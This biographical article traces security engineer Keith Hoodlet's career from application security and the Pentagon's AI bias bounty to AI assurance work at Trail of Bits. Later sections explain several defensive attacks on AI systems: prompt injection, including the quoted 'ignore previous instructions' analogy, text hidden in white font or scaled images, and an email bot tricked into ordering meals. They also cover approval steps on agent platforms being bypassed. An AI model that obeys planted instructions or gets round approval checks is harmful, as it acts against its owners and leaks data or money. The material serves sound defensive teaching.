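# Keith Hoodlet: career in application security and AI security

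## Early career in application security, to 2021

Keith Hoodlet is an American security engineer who directs security research at 1Password, which makes password-management software, and leads its research team, Off-by-1 Labs. He spent years in application security before working on AI security and winning the US Defense Department's 2024 contest for finding bias in AI systems. Application security involves finding, fixing and preventing security flaws in software, as distinct from defending networks or devices.

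Most of the record of that period comes from Hoodlet himself. He described those years at length around the start of 2021 in a podcast interview, AppSecEngineer's *Talking DevSecOps, SolarWinds, & Diablo with Keith Hoodlet*, and more briefly to Lewis (2026) in *No robots in the gym, with Keith Hoodlet*. The months of his job changes come mainly from Stackforce's *Keith Hoodlet*, a third-party copy of his professional profile.

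### From psychology to security

As a teenager, Hoodlet noticed that Battle.net, the online service for the computer game Diablo, let anyone with a trial account log in without a password under any name not already in use. He impersonated his friends, then wrote a small program that opened ten or eleven connections at once and flooded an opponent with messages until the opponent's dial-up connection failed. Security engineers would call the missing password check a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something it should not. His program was an exploit, which is input or code that makes use of a vulnerability.

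Hoodlet told AppSecEngineer that he took a degree in psychology because he could already write code but was not good with people. Stackforce lists the degree at Keene State College in New Hampshire, from 2007 to 2009. He graduated during the financial crisis and worked odd jobs for several years, then went back to study computer science at the University of New Hampshire (UNH) in 2014. UNH's *Competitions amp up skills, expose students to prospective employers* (2016) supports this account, describing him as a computer science major who already held a psychology degree and as vice president of the cybersecurity club. UNH was one of ten universities in the final of the 2015 National Cyber Analyst Challenge. Teams qualified by tracing a data breach at a fictitious company through more than 75 gigabytes of data.

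He left the four-year course after two years for a job at a small company that ran security for other organisations. The company hired him for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission and reporting what is found, but he mostly installed Splunk, a program for searching computer logs, at small businesses and government bodies. The employer was probably NuHarbor Security. Stackforce lists his posts there and at Veracode, a seller of code-scanning tools, as both beginning and ending in January 2016. So many of the early entries fall in a January that the original profile probably gave only years.

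He soon moved to Rapid7, a Boston company whose products find vulnerabilities in customers' systems. There he advised customers on vulnerability management (scanning for flaws, ranking them and getting them fixed) and trained their testers. Stackforce lists this job as ending in January 2017, but Hoodlet says he left in June. June fits better, because Security Weekly's *Keith Hoodlet, InfoSec Mentor Project* describes him as still at Rapid7 while he was reviving a mentoring scheme in 2017.

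The InfoSec Mentors Project matched newcomers to information security with experienced people. It began in about 2010, and Hoodlet later relaunched it with the help of Jimmy Vo, a former mentee of the project according to Marisa and Vo (2011). The new version ran for a little over three years. According to Hoodlet's *About securing.dev*, it had more than 500 users at its peak and connected more than 165 people with mentors before he and Vo archived it in 2020.

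### Attack Driven Development

Hoodlet had also begun to teach. He and his mentor, Casey Dunham, built a web hacking class for BSides Boston, a community conference Hoodlet helped organise, and about 20 students came. DerbyCon, a small and sought-after hacker conference, then accepted the class for 2017. Hoodlet calls that the turning point of his career.

The class grew out of a method he had worked out for himself and presented at three conferences in 2017 and 2018 as "Attack Driven Development". He claimed credit for the name but did not claim to have originated the idea. The abstract in InfoconDB's *Attack Driven Development* begins with the common complaint that computer science students learn to build software first and hear about its dangers later, if at all. Hoodlet proposed learning both together in short cycles of building a small application with a deliberate flaw, attacking it,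 fixing it a little and attacking it again. He told SC Magazine in *What is attack driven development* that he wanted "to make developers better security professionals, and security professionals better developers".

His standard example was a login page open to SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs put questions to a database. A careless login page pastes whatever the visitor types straight into the question, roughly like this:

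`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' AND password = 'secret'`

Hoodlet built a login page in Python that was vulnerable to SQL injection. Entering `alice' --` as the name would log a visitor in as Alice without a password, because the quotation mark ended the name early and the two dashes made the database ignore the rest of the line, including the password check. He attacked the page with Burp Suite (a tool for intercepting and altering web traffic) and watched in the logs how his input reached the database. Then he tightened the code slightly and repeated the process. He deliberately avoided the best available defence to see what each partial fix stopped and what still got through. He then studied other kinds of web flaw in the same way.

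The case for the method rests on his own progress. Using it, he learned several server tools and became able to build the vulnerable practice applications that a hacking class needs. That is decent evidence that the method suits a motivated person who can already program, but not that it would work for a large class of beginners.

### Bugcrowd and bounty hunting

In June 2017 Hoodlet joined Bugcrowd, which Casey Ellis had founded in 2012 to run bug bounties for other companies. Bug bounties pay outside researchers for valid reports of vulnerabilities. Hoodlet worked under Jason Haddix as a trust and security engineer and helped customers set up their bounty programmes. According to Stackforce, Hoodlet became a solutions architect in January 2018 and left that June.

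Suppose the faulty login page belongs to a company with a bounty. A researcher who gets in as Alice checks that the site is within the programme's scope, then sends a report with the exact input and the result. During triage, someone repeats the steps, checks that no earlier report covers the same flaw, and ranks it by severity. A login bypass would rank near the top. The company pays its fixed rate for that severity and puts a ticket in the developers' queue. A developer then writes a patch, a change to code meant to remove the vulnerability. Here, the patch would send the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so that a quotation mark in a name can't change the command. Someone then repeats the original attack to check whether the patch works.

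Hoodlet's *DevSecOps Essentials*, a series of posts from a few years later, gives much the same sequence and describes two ways it can fail. A company may mark a report "won't fix", refuse to pay, and then quietly fix the flaw. A researcher may also report a critical flaw in a system that was off limits. Hoodlet admits he has no great answer to either problem, beyond advising companies to treat researchers with empathy and respect.

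He also hunted bug bounties under the name "andMYhacks". On Security Weekly he explained how he mapped a target's internet-facing assets, picked out the promising ones and wrote reports faster. Bugcrowd lists andMYhacks among the first-time members of its 2018 MVP group. Members needed at least ten non-duplicate reports between July 2017 and June 2018, an acceptance rate of at least 80%, and a high average severity. According to Bugcrowd (2019), the group's 122 members earned close to 41% of the year's payouts. Hoodlet says he also reached the platform's top 100 that year.

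Hoodlet places both honours after he left Bugcrowd, but the qualifying year for the MVP group almost exactly matches his time on its staff. He must have filed those reports either as an employee or in the rest of June 2018 after he left. The notes to Exploring Information Security, a podcast he joined as a Bugcrowd solutions architect, already mention that he had a lot of bounty experience, which suggests he filed them as an employee.

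### Application Security Weekly

At DerbyCon in 2017, Paul Asadoorian, who ran the Security Weekly podcasts, suggested that Hoodlet start one on application security. The two launched Application Security Weekly in January 2018. It opened with the history of the field, then spent two episodes on the OWASP Top Ten, a widely used list of the most serious risks in web applications. By episode 15, according to Security Weekly's *Building Your AppSec Program*, the hosts were discussing how a company could build an application security programme with its developers.

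Hoodlet hosted episodes 0 to 55 of the podcast and left in March 2019 to focus on his day job. That year the security community site Peerlyst listed him among 50 influential people in DevSecOps, which he credits largely to the podcast. DevSecOps means building security checks into the process of writing and releasing software. It extends DevOps, in which developers and the people who run their software work as one group and release small changes often. Hoodlet had said on the podcast that DevSecOps did not exist, but within months the term was in his job title.

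### Thermo Fisher Scientific

Hoodlet's job at Thermo Fisher Scientific, a Fortune 100 maker of laboratory instruments and supplies, came out of a bug bounty programme he had helped to scope. The company bought the two-week programme from Bugcrowd in late 2017 to cover its main websites. Researchers found far more flaws than the company had expected, and it had almost nothing in place to deal with them. Bryan, Hoodlet's contact at the company, kept in touch, sent opinions on the podcast, and asked him which scanning tools to buy and which flaws to fix first. In April 2018 Bryan told Hoodlet it was time to show that he could do what he talked about, and asked for his résumé.

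Hoodlet started that year as the first employee to work only on application security. SC Media's *Keith Hoodlet* gives his title as Application Security Manager, and Stackforce gives his start date as June. Two or three months later, a reorganisation made him manager of DevSecOps and added the software inside laboratory devices to his remit, which already covered websites and mobile apps. Bryan expected the programme to take three years to build. According to Hoodlet, it grew in under 18 months from one person to a team of fewer than ten, covering more than 3,500 developers and a thousand applications. These figures show the programme's reach but not how many flaws the team removed.

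Much of the early work was finding where the code was kept. In spring 2019 Hoodlet visited a site in Finland where five developers were writing software to connect a laboratory instrument to the cloud. They kept their source code on a desktop computer in the lab. Across the hall, five more developers were writing nearly the same software for another instrument and kept their code on another desktop. The two teams did not work together. Hoodlet estimated their combined salaries at about $1 million a year, and later learned of at least seven such teams.

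His solution was to use a single version control system, the software that stores code and records every change to it, across the whole company. He told management that this would save money, and told developers that it would spare them maintenance work. At least three developers were helping to maintain one old system, he recalls in *You can't do "DevSecOps" without doing "DevOps"*, and the security team proposed to buy and run a replacement. With all the code in one place, his team could add its security checks there and cover every developer. In the same post, he advises security teams to start with the 20% of development teams that carry 80% of the risk.

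Hoodlet arranges the rest of the programme in layers. Code scanning follows version control and can flag the pasted-in text in the faulty login page before release. An application firewall then blocks requests that look like injection attempts, but it leaves the flaw in place, so he treats it as interest on a debt the company still owes. Next, automated tools attack the running site, and human testers finally look for flaws the other layers missed.

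Hoodlet wrote this up while working for GitHub, which sells version control and code scanning, the first two layers on his list. He had described the same foundations to AppSecEngineer months before he joined, so his employer's business is not a reason to distrust the list.

Hoodlet's hiring was unusual for the field. The best people he hired were engineers and developers, often straight out of college, who liked to automate things. One early recruit was a hardware hacker who had reported flaws in a Thermo Fisher device.

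### When a company is ready for a bounty

Hoodlet says a bounty suits a company that already has the people and processes to receive, check and act on a continuous stream of reports. He calls it a mistake to pay for outside testing before the other four layers are in place. For a company that wants a check on its work but could not keep up with a constant flow, he recommends a penetration test, which ends on a fixed date with a single report. The money is still wasted if nobody fixes the findings, and he notes that testers who return a year later often find the same flaws.

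Hoodlet then partly contradicts this rule by remarking that a bounty is also a cheap way to show management how badly it needs to spend on security. He uses Thermo Fisher as an example of both points. The company was nowhere near ready, but the bad result led to his hiring and to the programme he built. The two positions are consistent if the company can survive the embarrassment and has someone inside who will use it, since without that person it has only paid for a list of open flaws.

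At Thermo Fisher, Hoodlet started with a vulnerability disclosure programme, which invites reports without promising payment. Some researchers contributed regularly and patiently, and the company eventually paid them.

### Security as part of the work

In October 2018 Hoodlet gave a conference keynote in Melbourne titled "We Broke the Build: How Security Failed the DevOps Movement". Developers "break the build" when a faulty change stops the software from compiling or passing its tests, and Hoodlet was accusing his own profession of doing the same. According to Shine Solutions' *OWASP AppSec Day 2018* (2018), he argued that security teams had not kept up with DevOps, so colleagues saw them as blockers and companies lost part of the benefit of small, frequent releases. Another speaker that day said that one security specialist for every 200 developers was not uncommon. Hoodlet's team at Thermo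 Fisher would later have nearly twice that many developers per specialist, which helps explain why he cared so much about getting developers to do security work themselves.

By 2020 Hoodlet had a shorter formula, "Security is a Feature", which he presented at GitHub's Universe conference. He explained to Hacking into Security that features get money, time, testing and maintenance, while security work often gets none of these. GitHub (2021) referred its readers to the talk.

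In April 2020, just as the pandemic sent staff home, Thermo Fisher moved Hoodlet out of security to run its email, office software and video conferencing. When email stopped, everyone called at once, whereas in security he had had to persuade people that anything was broken. The job softened his attitude to other teams. He admitted to AppSecEngineer that he used to demand fixes without caring what else those teams had to keep running. He compared security people to ambulance drivers who drop the patient at the door. He wanted them to work alongside developers, like specialists inside the hospital, with each group having a general knowledge of the other's field.

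The interview came soon after the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software. Hoodlet concluded from the attack that companies should focus less on perfect protection and more on fast repair, to the point where they could replace one supplier's component with another's without customers noticing. That requires knowing which components are in use. Weigand's *DevSecOps* reports that Hoodlet, at an online event, described much of DevSecOps as keeping that inventory and recommended tools that warn developers when a component has a known flaw.

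He also told AppSecEngineer's listeners to start learning AI theory. Thinking of GPT-3, the text generator OpenAI released in 2020, he imagined AI systems that would maintain a company's software and patch it on the fly, perhaps a decade away. Models were writing patches well before that, and he has since researched whether anyone should trust them. According to Stackforce's dates, Thermo Fisher made him a director in May 2021, and he left for GitHub that October.

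## GitHub and the Defense Department's AI bias bounty, 2021 to 2024

### Code scanning and Autofix

Hoodlet joined GitHub in November 2021 to help customers use its code scanner. According to Stackforce, he wrote new queries that found exploitable vulnerabilities in customers' code and fixed problems in the public queries. The queries run on CodeQL, which GitHub describes as an engine that lets people search code much as they would search a database.

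For the faulty login page, a query would list the places where a visitor's text enters the program and the places where the program sends a command to its database. It would then find every route between them on which nothing makes the text safe. The scanner can only follow routes whose starting points it recognises, so if a company reads web requests through its own function, someone has to add that function to the query. Hoodlet probably did a good deal of this work for customers.

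A year later he became a principal security specialist, advising companies in fields such as insurance, healthcare and car-making on DevSecOps. His work came to involve AI through a feature called Autofix. A scanner's alert shows developers where a flaw is, but they still have to write the patch. In November 2023, GitHub (2023) announced a preview of Autofix, which would draft the patch as well. Scans run on a schedule or when a developer proposes a change, and GitHub's *Fixing security vulnerabilities with AI* (2024) explains that Autofix then uses AI to suggest fixes for the flaws found. The AI is a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and produces text or code in answer to a prompt.

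Hoodlet took part in red teaming Autofix, which reached its first customers in January 2024 by his account. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an adversary would. On the login page, a red team would test whether Autofix could suggest a patch that silences the alert but still lets a stray quotation mark through. It might also plant a comment in the code to make the model produce a bad patch. His profile mentions the assessments but gives no results.

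### The contest

On 29 January 2024 the US Defense Department opened its first bias bounty, a bug bounty that pays for proof that an AI system treats groups of people unfairly. The sponsor was its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which works to speed up the department's use of AI. According to the announcement, reprinted in MilitarySpot's *CDAO Launches First DoD AI Bias Bounty* (2024), there would be two exercises, and the public could join the first without coding experience. ConductorAI, a software firm, ran the contest with Bugcrowd, which Hoodlet had left almost six years earlier.

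The prize money came to $24,000. Nextgov's *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* takes that figure from the organisers' brief, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon kicks off public bounty for biased chatbots* takes it from the event's website. The department gave the closing date as 27 February, but the website gave 11 March, so the contest may have run over, or the later date may have covered its second round. The announcement describes the target only as an open-source chatbot, and Hoodlet doesn't name the model either. Nobody outside the contest can therefore run his prompts on the same system, which makes his results hard to check.

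Most of the public's inside knowledge of the contest comes from *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias* (2024), a post Hoodlet wrote after winning. Researchers typed prompts into a chat window and pressed a button to report the responses. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings advanced to a second round, which paid most of the money to the top three.

A valid finding had to involve a class of people protected by federal law, such as a race, a religion, an age group or pregnant women. The brief quoted by Nextgov defined bias in the legal sense, as output with "a disproportionate impact" on such a class, and more loosely, as prejudice or unfair inaccuracies in a model's behaviour. Much of the trouble that followed arose because the legal definition concerns a pattern across many decisions, while a researcher's report usually contained one conversation.

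### Disputes over triage

Hoodlet acknowledges that the organisers had no taxonomy for scoring findings and no clear guidelines for deciding whether a finding showed bias at all. Judging whether a sentence about women is biased is much harder than confirming a login bypass, which a checker can test by entering the same input and seeing whether it gives access to the account.

In several of his early tests, the model described women as likely to be caretakers in the home. The organisers dismissed such findings as "Not Applicable" when the model had hedged with words such as "might" or "likely". They were partly right, since a hedged generalisation does not by itself put anyone at a disadvantage. But it could still influence an officer who asked the same chatbot whom to send on a long deployment.

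Other reports passed the reproduction stage, but Bugcrowd then told him, without explanation, that the client saw no bias in the output. The handling of about a dozen reports in the qualifying round made him furious. Bugcrowd had ranked them priority 3, although ConductorAI's scores put them at priority 2 under its own rubric. The organisers had already moved them to "Unresolved", Bugcrowd's status for valid reports that still need a fix. When Hoodlet asked for the correct priority, their status changed to "Not Applicable". He believes they would have earned him points if he had not asked.

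Only Hoodlet's account of this is public. The organisers may have reviewed the reports again and decided they had been wrong to accept them, but reversing a dozen acceptances without giving reasons is poor practice in any bounty.

Hoodlet also gave the organisers credit, writing that they were trying something new and had put up with a lot from the researchers. He went to a debriefing with ConductorAI and Bugcrowd intending to air his grievances, but found it cordial and productive. He urged them to explain their decisions more openly and to announce when they had seen enough of one type of finding, so that researchers would stop sending it.

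### How he tested the model

Just before the second round, ConductorAI changed some rules to steer researchers towards the findings it wanted. Hoodlet also changed his approach, arriving at one he likened to the scientific method.

He started with tasks that the military might plausibly give a chatbot, as the rules required. One was to choose people from a roster for officer training, and another was to decide which whistleblower complaints deserved further review. He kept most of the prompt constant and changed the "independent variable(s)" he wanted to test. The cleanest test changes a single attribute, such as a candidate's sex, though the plural suggests that he sometimes changed several. He then ran the prompt repeatedly to see whether the model kept making the same choice.

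Finally, he recorded the test and attached the recording to his report so that the triage team could see the result repeat. In the recordings, he also showed the team how to use a free chatbot to restore formatting that his prompts had lost in the chat window. After that, more of his findings seemed to pass triage quickly.

He also used other LLMs to prepare material. Later that year, on the Your AI Injection podcast episode *Can Hackers Hijack Your Chatbot?*, he recalled that OpenAI's service sometimes refused to help because it detected that he was asking for prompts meant to produce bad output.

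Hoodlet's psychology degree also helped make up for a lack of resources on testing AI for bias, according to the notes for SC Media's *Hacking AI Bias with Human Techniques*, episode 284 of the Application Security Weekly podcast, which he had once hosted. In May 2024, on Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast's *More VDP Chats & AI Bias Bounty Strats with Keith Hoodlet*, he discussed using human biases and mental shortcuts to predict where a chatbot will go wrong. A tester who knows that people tend to picture an officer as a man can reasonably guess that a model trained on human writing will do the same.

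### What he found

Hoodlet submitted 150 findings, some of which the organisers rejected. He does not say how many they accepted, although his win suggests that they accepted a good share.

Gender bias came up most often. The model treated superior officers as men and would answer "yes, sir!" in some circumstances. It assigned human resources work to women and software development to men. Hoodlet says it "absolutely discriminated" against pregnant women, and that bias against non-binary people felt very easy to trigger, though he seldom tested for it. When a prompt asked which companies' proposals should go forward and included details of the chief executives, the model regularly favoured companies led by men with traditional Anglo-Saxon names.

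In one case, Hoodlet explicitly told the model to select a diverse group for a fictitious medical research project, because many factors might affect how well the project worked in the field. The model still tended to choose young men.

He also broke the chatbot by accident when he asked about changes to abortion law. It refused to answer and got stuck repeating the word "rules". The organisers marked that report "Not Applicable" too, which was reasonable because the loop was a fault but not evidence of bias.

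### What ten identical answers prove

Hoodlet's strongest-sounding evidence was that he could make the model select the same three of five people ten times in a row. He wrote that this would happen by chance less than 0.06% of the time.

There are ten ways to choose three people from five. If the model chose at random, its first run could produce any trio, and each of the next nine runs would have a one in ten chance of matching it:

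(1/10)⁹ = 0.000000001, or one in a billion

His bound is true but very loose. Even the chance of five matching runs would fall below it, at one in 10,000, or 0.01%. He did not show how he reached his figure, but he may have calculated the chance of selecting one particular person ten times in a row and misplaced the decimal point. Each person has a three in five chance of selection in a random run, so that chance is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

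Even odds of one in a billion only rule out random choice, and a chatbot can give consistent answers for ordinary reasons. An LLM assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely one. When the temperature is near zero, the same prompt produces nearly the same answer every time, so ten runs give little more information than one. The model could also have picked the three best-qualified people, or the first three on the list, every time.

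A tester can separate these explanations by changing the attribute. If all five candidates have equally good records, three are men, and the model picks the three men, the tester can leave the records in place and move only the names and pronouns. The three men can be placed on the list in ten ways. A model that always picks the first three candidates, regardless of sex, will pick three men in only one of those arrangements. A model that picks the three men in all ten is choosing by the names and pronouns.

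This test works even on a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, because each arrangement is a new prompt. But if the tester changes sex, age and surname together, the result shows only that at least one of them affected the choice, not which one. Hoodlet's post describes the procedure but doesn't include the rosters, so readers can't tell how strictly he kept the attributes separate.

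### What came of the contest

In April 2024 Bugcrowd turned the idea into a commercial service, in which companies and government agencies pay researchers for each bias they demonstrate in an LLM application (Bugcrowd, 2024). ConductorAI's founder, Zach Long, called the partnership "highly successful" in the same release. In *Dave Gerry And Casey Ellis On Tackling AI Bias*, Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, told Harris that the contest was a successful pilot. He compared an undeclared bias in a model to a software flaw its maker doesn't yet know about. Both men had a service to sell, and neither gave a count of confirmed findings.

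Bugcrowd also dealt with one of the problems Hoodlet had described by adding AI data bias to its taxonomy for rating vulnerabilities in *VRT Update (1.14)*. In July 2024, it published a post explaining the new category. Hoodlet's complaints may have contributed to the change, but he was one of many researchers in the contest.

The second bounty promised in January does not seem to have taken place, at least as a paid public contest. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reproduces a January 2025 Defense Department release that mentions the financial bounty of spring 2024, then describes a different sort of exercise, for which it mentions no prize money. Humane Intelligence, a technology non-profit, had more than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the military health system, test three LLMs on summarising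 clinical notes and giving medical advice. The participants reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

Officials would not name the models or describe the biases in any detail, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare system'* (2025). They said the CDAO was writing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run such tests themselves. The medical exercise may have replaced the second bounty. Its testers knew the work the chatbots were meant to do, which should make realistic failures easier to tell from contrived ones.

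### His conclusions in 2024

Hoodlet argued in his post that a company can't remove bias by adding hidden instructions to a chatbot. He reasoned that a model trained on text in which most chief executives are older white men will reproduce that pattern, and that an instruction doesn't change the training. He wrote that the only remedy is to curate the training data, which is slow and expensive.

The medical research case supports Hoodlet, as does his later recollection on Your AI Injection that the contest model had only a system prompt (the hidden instructions) to guard against bias. But this is evidence only that some instructions failed on one model, not that better ones would fail or that instructions would fail on every model. Elsewhere in the post, Hoodlet concedes that costly measures during training can reduce biased output. Developers routinely train a model further after it has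 learned from raw text, for example by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. This changes the model's behaviour without anyone cleaning up the original text, so Hoodlet's "only" was too strong.

On the podcast he suggested another safeguard, a second model that checks the first one's answers. He thought this had worked better at OpenAI than the system prompt had in the contest. A checker can catch a slur or an openly sexist remark, but it would struggle with his more serious findings. A list of three qualified men looks harmless unless someone compares it with the lists the model produces when the names change.

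Inspecting the model's internal workings might avoid that problem, but RSA Conference reports that researchers disagree about how far to trust the tools for doing so. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, described its results with sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, as disappointing for the effort involved. For now, a company that wants to know whether its instruction works would do better to run the name-swapping test on its own task, with and without the instruction.

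Hoodlet also insisted that LLMs do not think or understand and only reproduce the statistics of their training data. His findings don't depend on this claim, since people think and are biased too. The claim has proved a poor guide to what the models would be able to do. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, writes that existing models can mount sophisticated cyber attacks. Hoodlet returned to the question of machine reasoning in his next job.

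He was much more hopeful about AI for programming, where he argued that personal characteristics rarely matter and there is usually a right and a wrong way to build something. He asked GitHub's Copilot Chat where user input entered an unfamiliar application, and more than once it had led him to a shortcut that he could then check. He disclosed twice in the post that he worked for GitHub, which sells the tool.

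The stronger part of this argument is that code can be checked. A developer can test a patched login page by attacking it, but nobody can tell whether a single shortlist of job applicants is fair by inspecting it. The claim that programming avoids bias is weaker, because programmers also write the software that ranks applicants. Even an unbiased AI-written patch may also fail to fix the flaw.

On Application Security Weekly, Hoodlet and the hosts discussed AI security and AI safety as "very different concepts", in the words of SC Media. Rescorla similarly distinguishes systems that misbehave without an attacker from systems that an attacker manipulates through crafted input. A chatbot fails at safety if it passes over the pregnant candidates on a roster from an honest clerk, and at security if it follows an instruction, hidden in a candidate's application, to rank that candidate first.

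Safety and security failures need different remedies. Better access controls would not help the pregnant candidates, and a perfectly fair model might still follow the hidden sentence. The bias bounty used security methods to look for safety failures, which helps explain why Hoodlet, a bug hunter with a psychology degree, did well in it. In June 2024 he left GitHub for the security firm Trail of Bits, to direct its work on AI systems and conventional software.

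## AI and application security assurance at Trail of Bits, 2024 to 2026

Trail of Bits is a consulting and research firm that reviews other organisations' code and system designs. Hoodlet said on Your AI Injection that he ran its team for application security and AI assurance. AI assurance means assessing whether an AI system, including both the model and the software around it, is safe and secure enough for its use.

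Sources differ on his job title. SC Media's *Finding a Use for GenAI in AppSec* (2025) calls him an Engineering Director, and a September 2025 entry in ivy.fm's *Podcasts about keithhoodlet* calls him director of engineering for AI, machine learning and application security. In early 2026 Timothy De Block, who hosts the Exploring Information Security podcast, introduced him as a Security Researcher. Hoodlet may have changed roles shortly before he left that February, or De Block may have been describing his work rather than giving his title.

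Trail of Bits published a lot of AI security research in this period, most of it by people other than Hoodlet. Its *2025 Year in Review* credits his colleagues with finding the AI vulnerabilities it lists, and names him as a guest on six podcasts and one of four speakers in a webinar. A separate research group built Buttercup, the firm's automated system for finding and patching flaws, which won $3 million as runner-up in a US government contest. On this record, Hoodlet was a manager and spokesman. His team's work for clients is harder to judge because few of the reports on it are public.

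### What a review examines

Hoodlet's clients were mostly companies that build AI products or host other people's models. He said a firm that only sends its customers' questions to OpenAI or Google seldom needed his team, just as a small business with a WordPress site seldom would. For one client that was training robots from human demonstrations, his team looked at how the robot stored its recordings, how the recordings were sent to the cloud, and whether the resulting training data was clean.

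*AI/ML Security and Safety*, a Trail of Bits service page from after he left, describes much the same scope. Reviewers check where the training data came from and who could have altered it. They examine the model files, the hardware the model runs on, and the application around it. They also test agents, models that can use tools such as a web browser or a mail account.

A job usually began with a design review, if the client was still building the system, or a threat model, which sets out who might attack the system, how, and for what data. The team then read the code and attacked the running system to show which flaws an attacker could exploit. The client decided what to fix, and the team checked the fixes. Hoodlet's public example is Gradio 5, software from the model-sharing company Hugging Face for giving a model a web interface. Hugging Face fixed the problems Trail of Bits found and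 published the firm's report.

Most problems were ordinary ones, such as weak authentication or missing logs, but some old flaws became more expensive. An attacker who traps a server in an endless loop knocks it offline, and if the server runs on rented AI chips, the loop also runs up a potentially ruinous bill.

### The chatbot and the data lake

Hoodlet's best example of an ordinary mistake in an AI product involves a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation to answer employees' questions from company documents. A program indexes the documents, finds the passages that best match a question and pastes them into the prompt. The LLM writes its answer from those passages.

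Suppose a company keeps all its data in one "data lake", including its accounts, executive decisions and staff appraisals. Its chatbot's search program can read the whole lake and never checks who is asking. A warehouse clerk who can't open the personnel folder asks the chatbot what managers wrote about a colleague this year. The program finds the appraisal and the model summarises it, so the clerk learns what it says without needing an exploit.

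Hoodlet said that friends who were bug bounty hunters had found a large company's test chatbot online, connected to a data lake, and had got personal and personnel records by chatting with it. When he warned developers about such attacks, they often asked who would do that.

Deep Dhillon, the host of Your AI Injection, said that access rights must apply to the data at every step through to the answer. The search should run with the clerk's permissions, so that the appraisal never reaches the model. This is safer than telling the chatbot to keep appraisals secret, because the appraisal would still be in the prompt and a cleverly worded question might still get it out. Hoodlet also wanted companies to divide up the data lake and to log and monitor what people ask.

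A tester can check the fix by logging in as the clerk, asking for the appraisal, and looking at both the answer and the passages the program retrieved. Catching the mistake in a design review takes less work, because a reviewer only has to ask which account the search program uses.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is hostile text that a model takes as instructions. Permissions don't help when the person asking is entitled to the data but someone else has planted instructions in it. Schneier (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, compares prompt injection to a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and then tells the cashier to ignore previous instructions and hand over the money in the till. An LLM may comply with such a request, though a cashier would refuse.

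The clean fix for the faulty login page was to send the visitor's text to the database separately from the command. Nobody has an equally clean fix for an LLM, because it receives the developer's instructions, the retrieved documents and the user's message as one run of text. In a sponsored Risky Business interview conducted by Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd in September 2025, Hoodlet argued that the problem is unsolvable.

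In an earlier conversation with De Block, Hoodlet described prompt injection as social engineering applied to a machine. Attackers hide instructions in white text or in characters that take up no space on screen. His colleagues Kikimora Morozova and Suha Sabi Hussain found a way to hide them in images. The image looks harmless at full size, but many systems shrink images before passing them to the model, and the hidden words appear in the smaller version.

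If a model can always be fooled, the sensible course is to limit what a fooled model can do. Hoodlet's advice was to treat LLM security as API security, an API being the interface through which one program asks another to act. If a customer talks a chatbot into promising a refund, the refund program should still check the order for itself. He also recommended several published design patterns:

- Users click buttons for a few safe actions instead of typing freely.
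- The system splits a long input into pieces and processes them separately, so that a hidden instruction is less likely to survive whole.
- One model turns the user's request into a short program before anything reads untrusted text. In CaMeL, the best-known version, ordinary software runs that program, and a second model with no access to tools reads the untrusted text.

All of these make the product less flexible, which is probably why companies also buy filters to put between their application and the model. De Block's notes compare the filters to web application firewalls. Hoodlet had earlier called such firewalls interest on a debt the company still owes, and the same applies to these filters. Hoodlet favoured using a second model as a checker, but Dhillon said he had always found a way past such checkers. Hoodlet agreed that attackers and defenders would keep overtaking each other.

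He was less convincing on testing. He argued that attacking a finished chatbot with prompts comes too late, because by then no manager will stop the release, and that finding a nonsense string that works doesn't explain why it works. His description fits many companies. But reading the code around a model doesn't show how the model will respond to a given sentence, and Hoodlet had won the bias bounty by prompting a finished chatbot.

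### Model files and invented packages

Many developers save AI models in pickle, a Python file format that can contain instructions as well as data. Loading the file runs those instructions before anyone types a prompt, so an attacker who uploads a model that looks useful can take over the computers of people who try it. Harmon, Sultanik and colleagues presented the problem for Trail of Bits in *Exploiting Machine Learning Pickle Files* (2021), three years before Hoodlet joined. He discussed it in 2025 on The MLSecOps Podcast's *From Pickle Files to Polyglots*.

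The safest remedy is a format that holds only the model's numbers, such as safetensors, which the firm reviewed in 2023. For people who must open pickle files, the firm added a scanner to its Fickling tool in September 2025. The scanner checks files against an allowlist of permitted contents, which works better here than a list of known attacks because attackers can always invent new attacks.

Hoodlet also warned De Block about what he called hallucination squatting. Programmers build software from packages that other people publish, and an LLM writing code sometimes calls for a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who notices the invented name can publish malware under it, and a developer who then accepts code that uses that name installs the malware. A company can prevent this by letting its build system fetch only approved packages. An inventory of software components, which Hoodlet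 had recommended since he worked at Thermo Fisher, would also show the attacker's package.

### Agents with mail and money

By early 2026, AI agents worried Hoodlet most. He told De Block that people who let them use browsers, payment methods and the folder holding their login keys were running with katanas rather than scissors. He also described someone who got free DoorDash lunches for a week by tricking a friend's email-connected bot into ordering them. Hoodlet is the only source for this story, but the mechanism is plausible, because a bot that reads incoming email has no reliable way to distinguish its owner's requests from anyone else's.

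To prevent a repeat of the refund case, the payment program should require the owner's approval and enforce a spending limit, and the bot must not be able to bypass the approval or change the limit. The bot may still read mail and draft an order. In October 2025 Hoodlet's colleague Will Vandevanter reported bypassing the human approval step on three agent platforms and running commands on their systems, according to Trail of Bits.

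### Whether models reason

Hoodlet's forecasts about AI models have proved less reliable than his advice on securing them. In an episode of Your AI Injection released in February 2025, he said that "there is no reasoning in large language models," including the most advanced ones. That March he returned to Application Security Weekly for episode 323, which accompanied his post on AI security, reasoning and bias.

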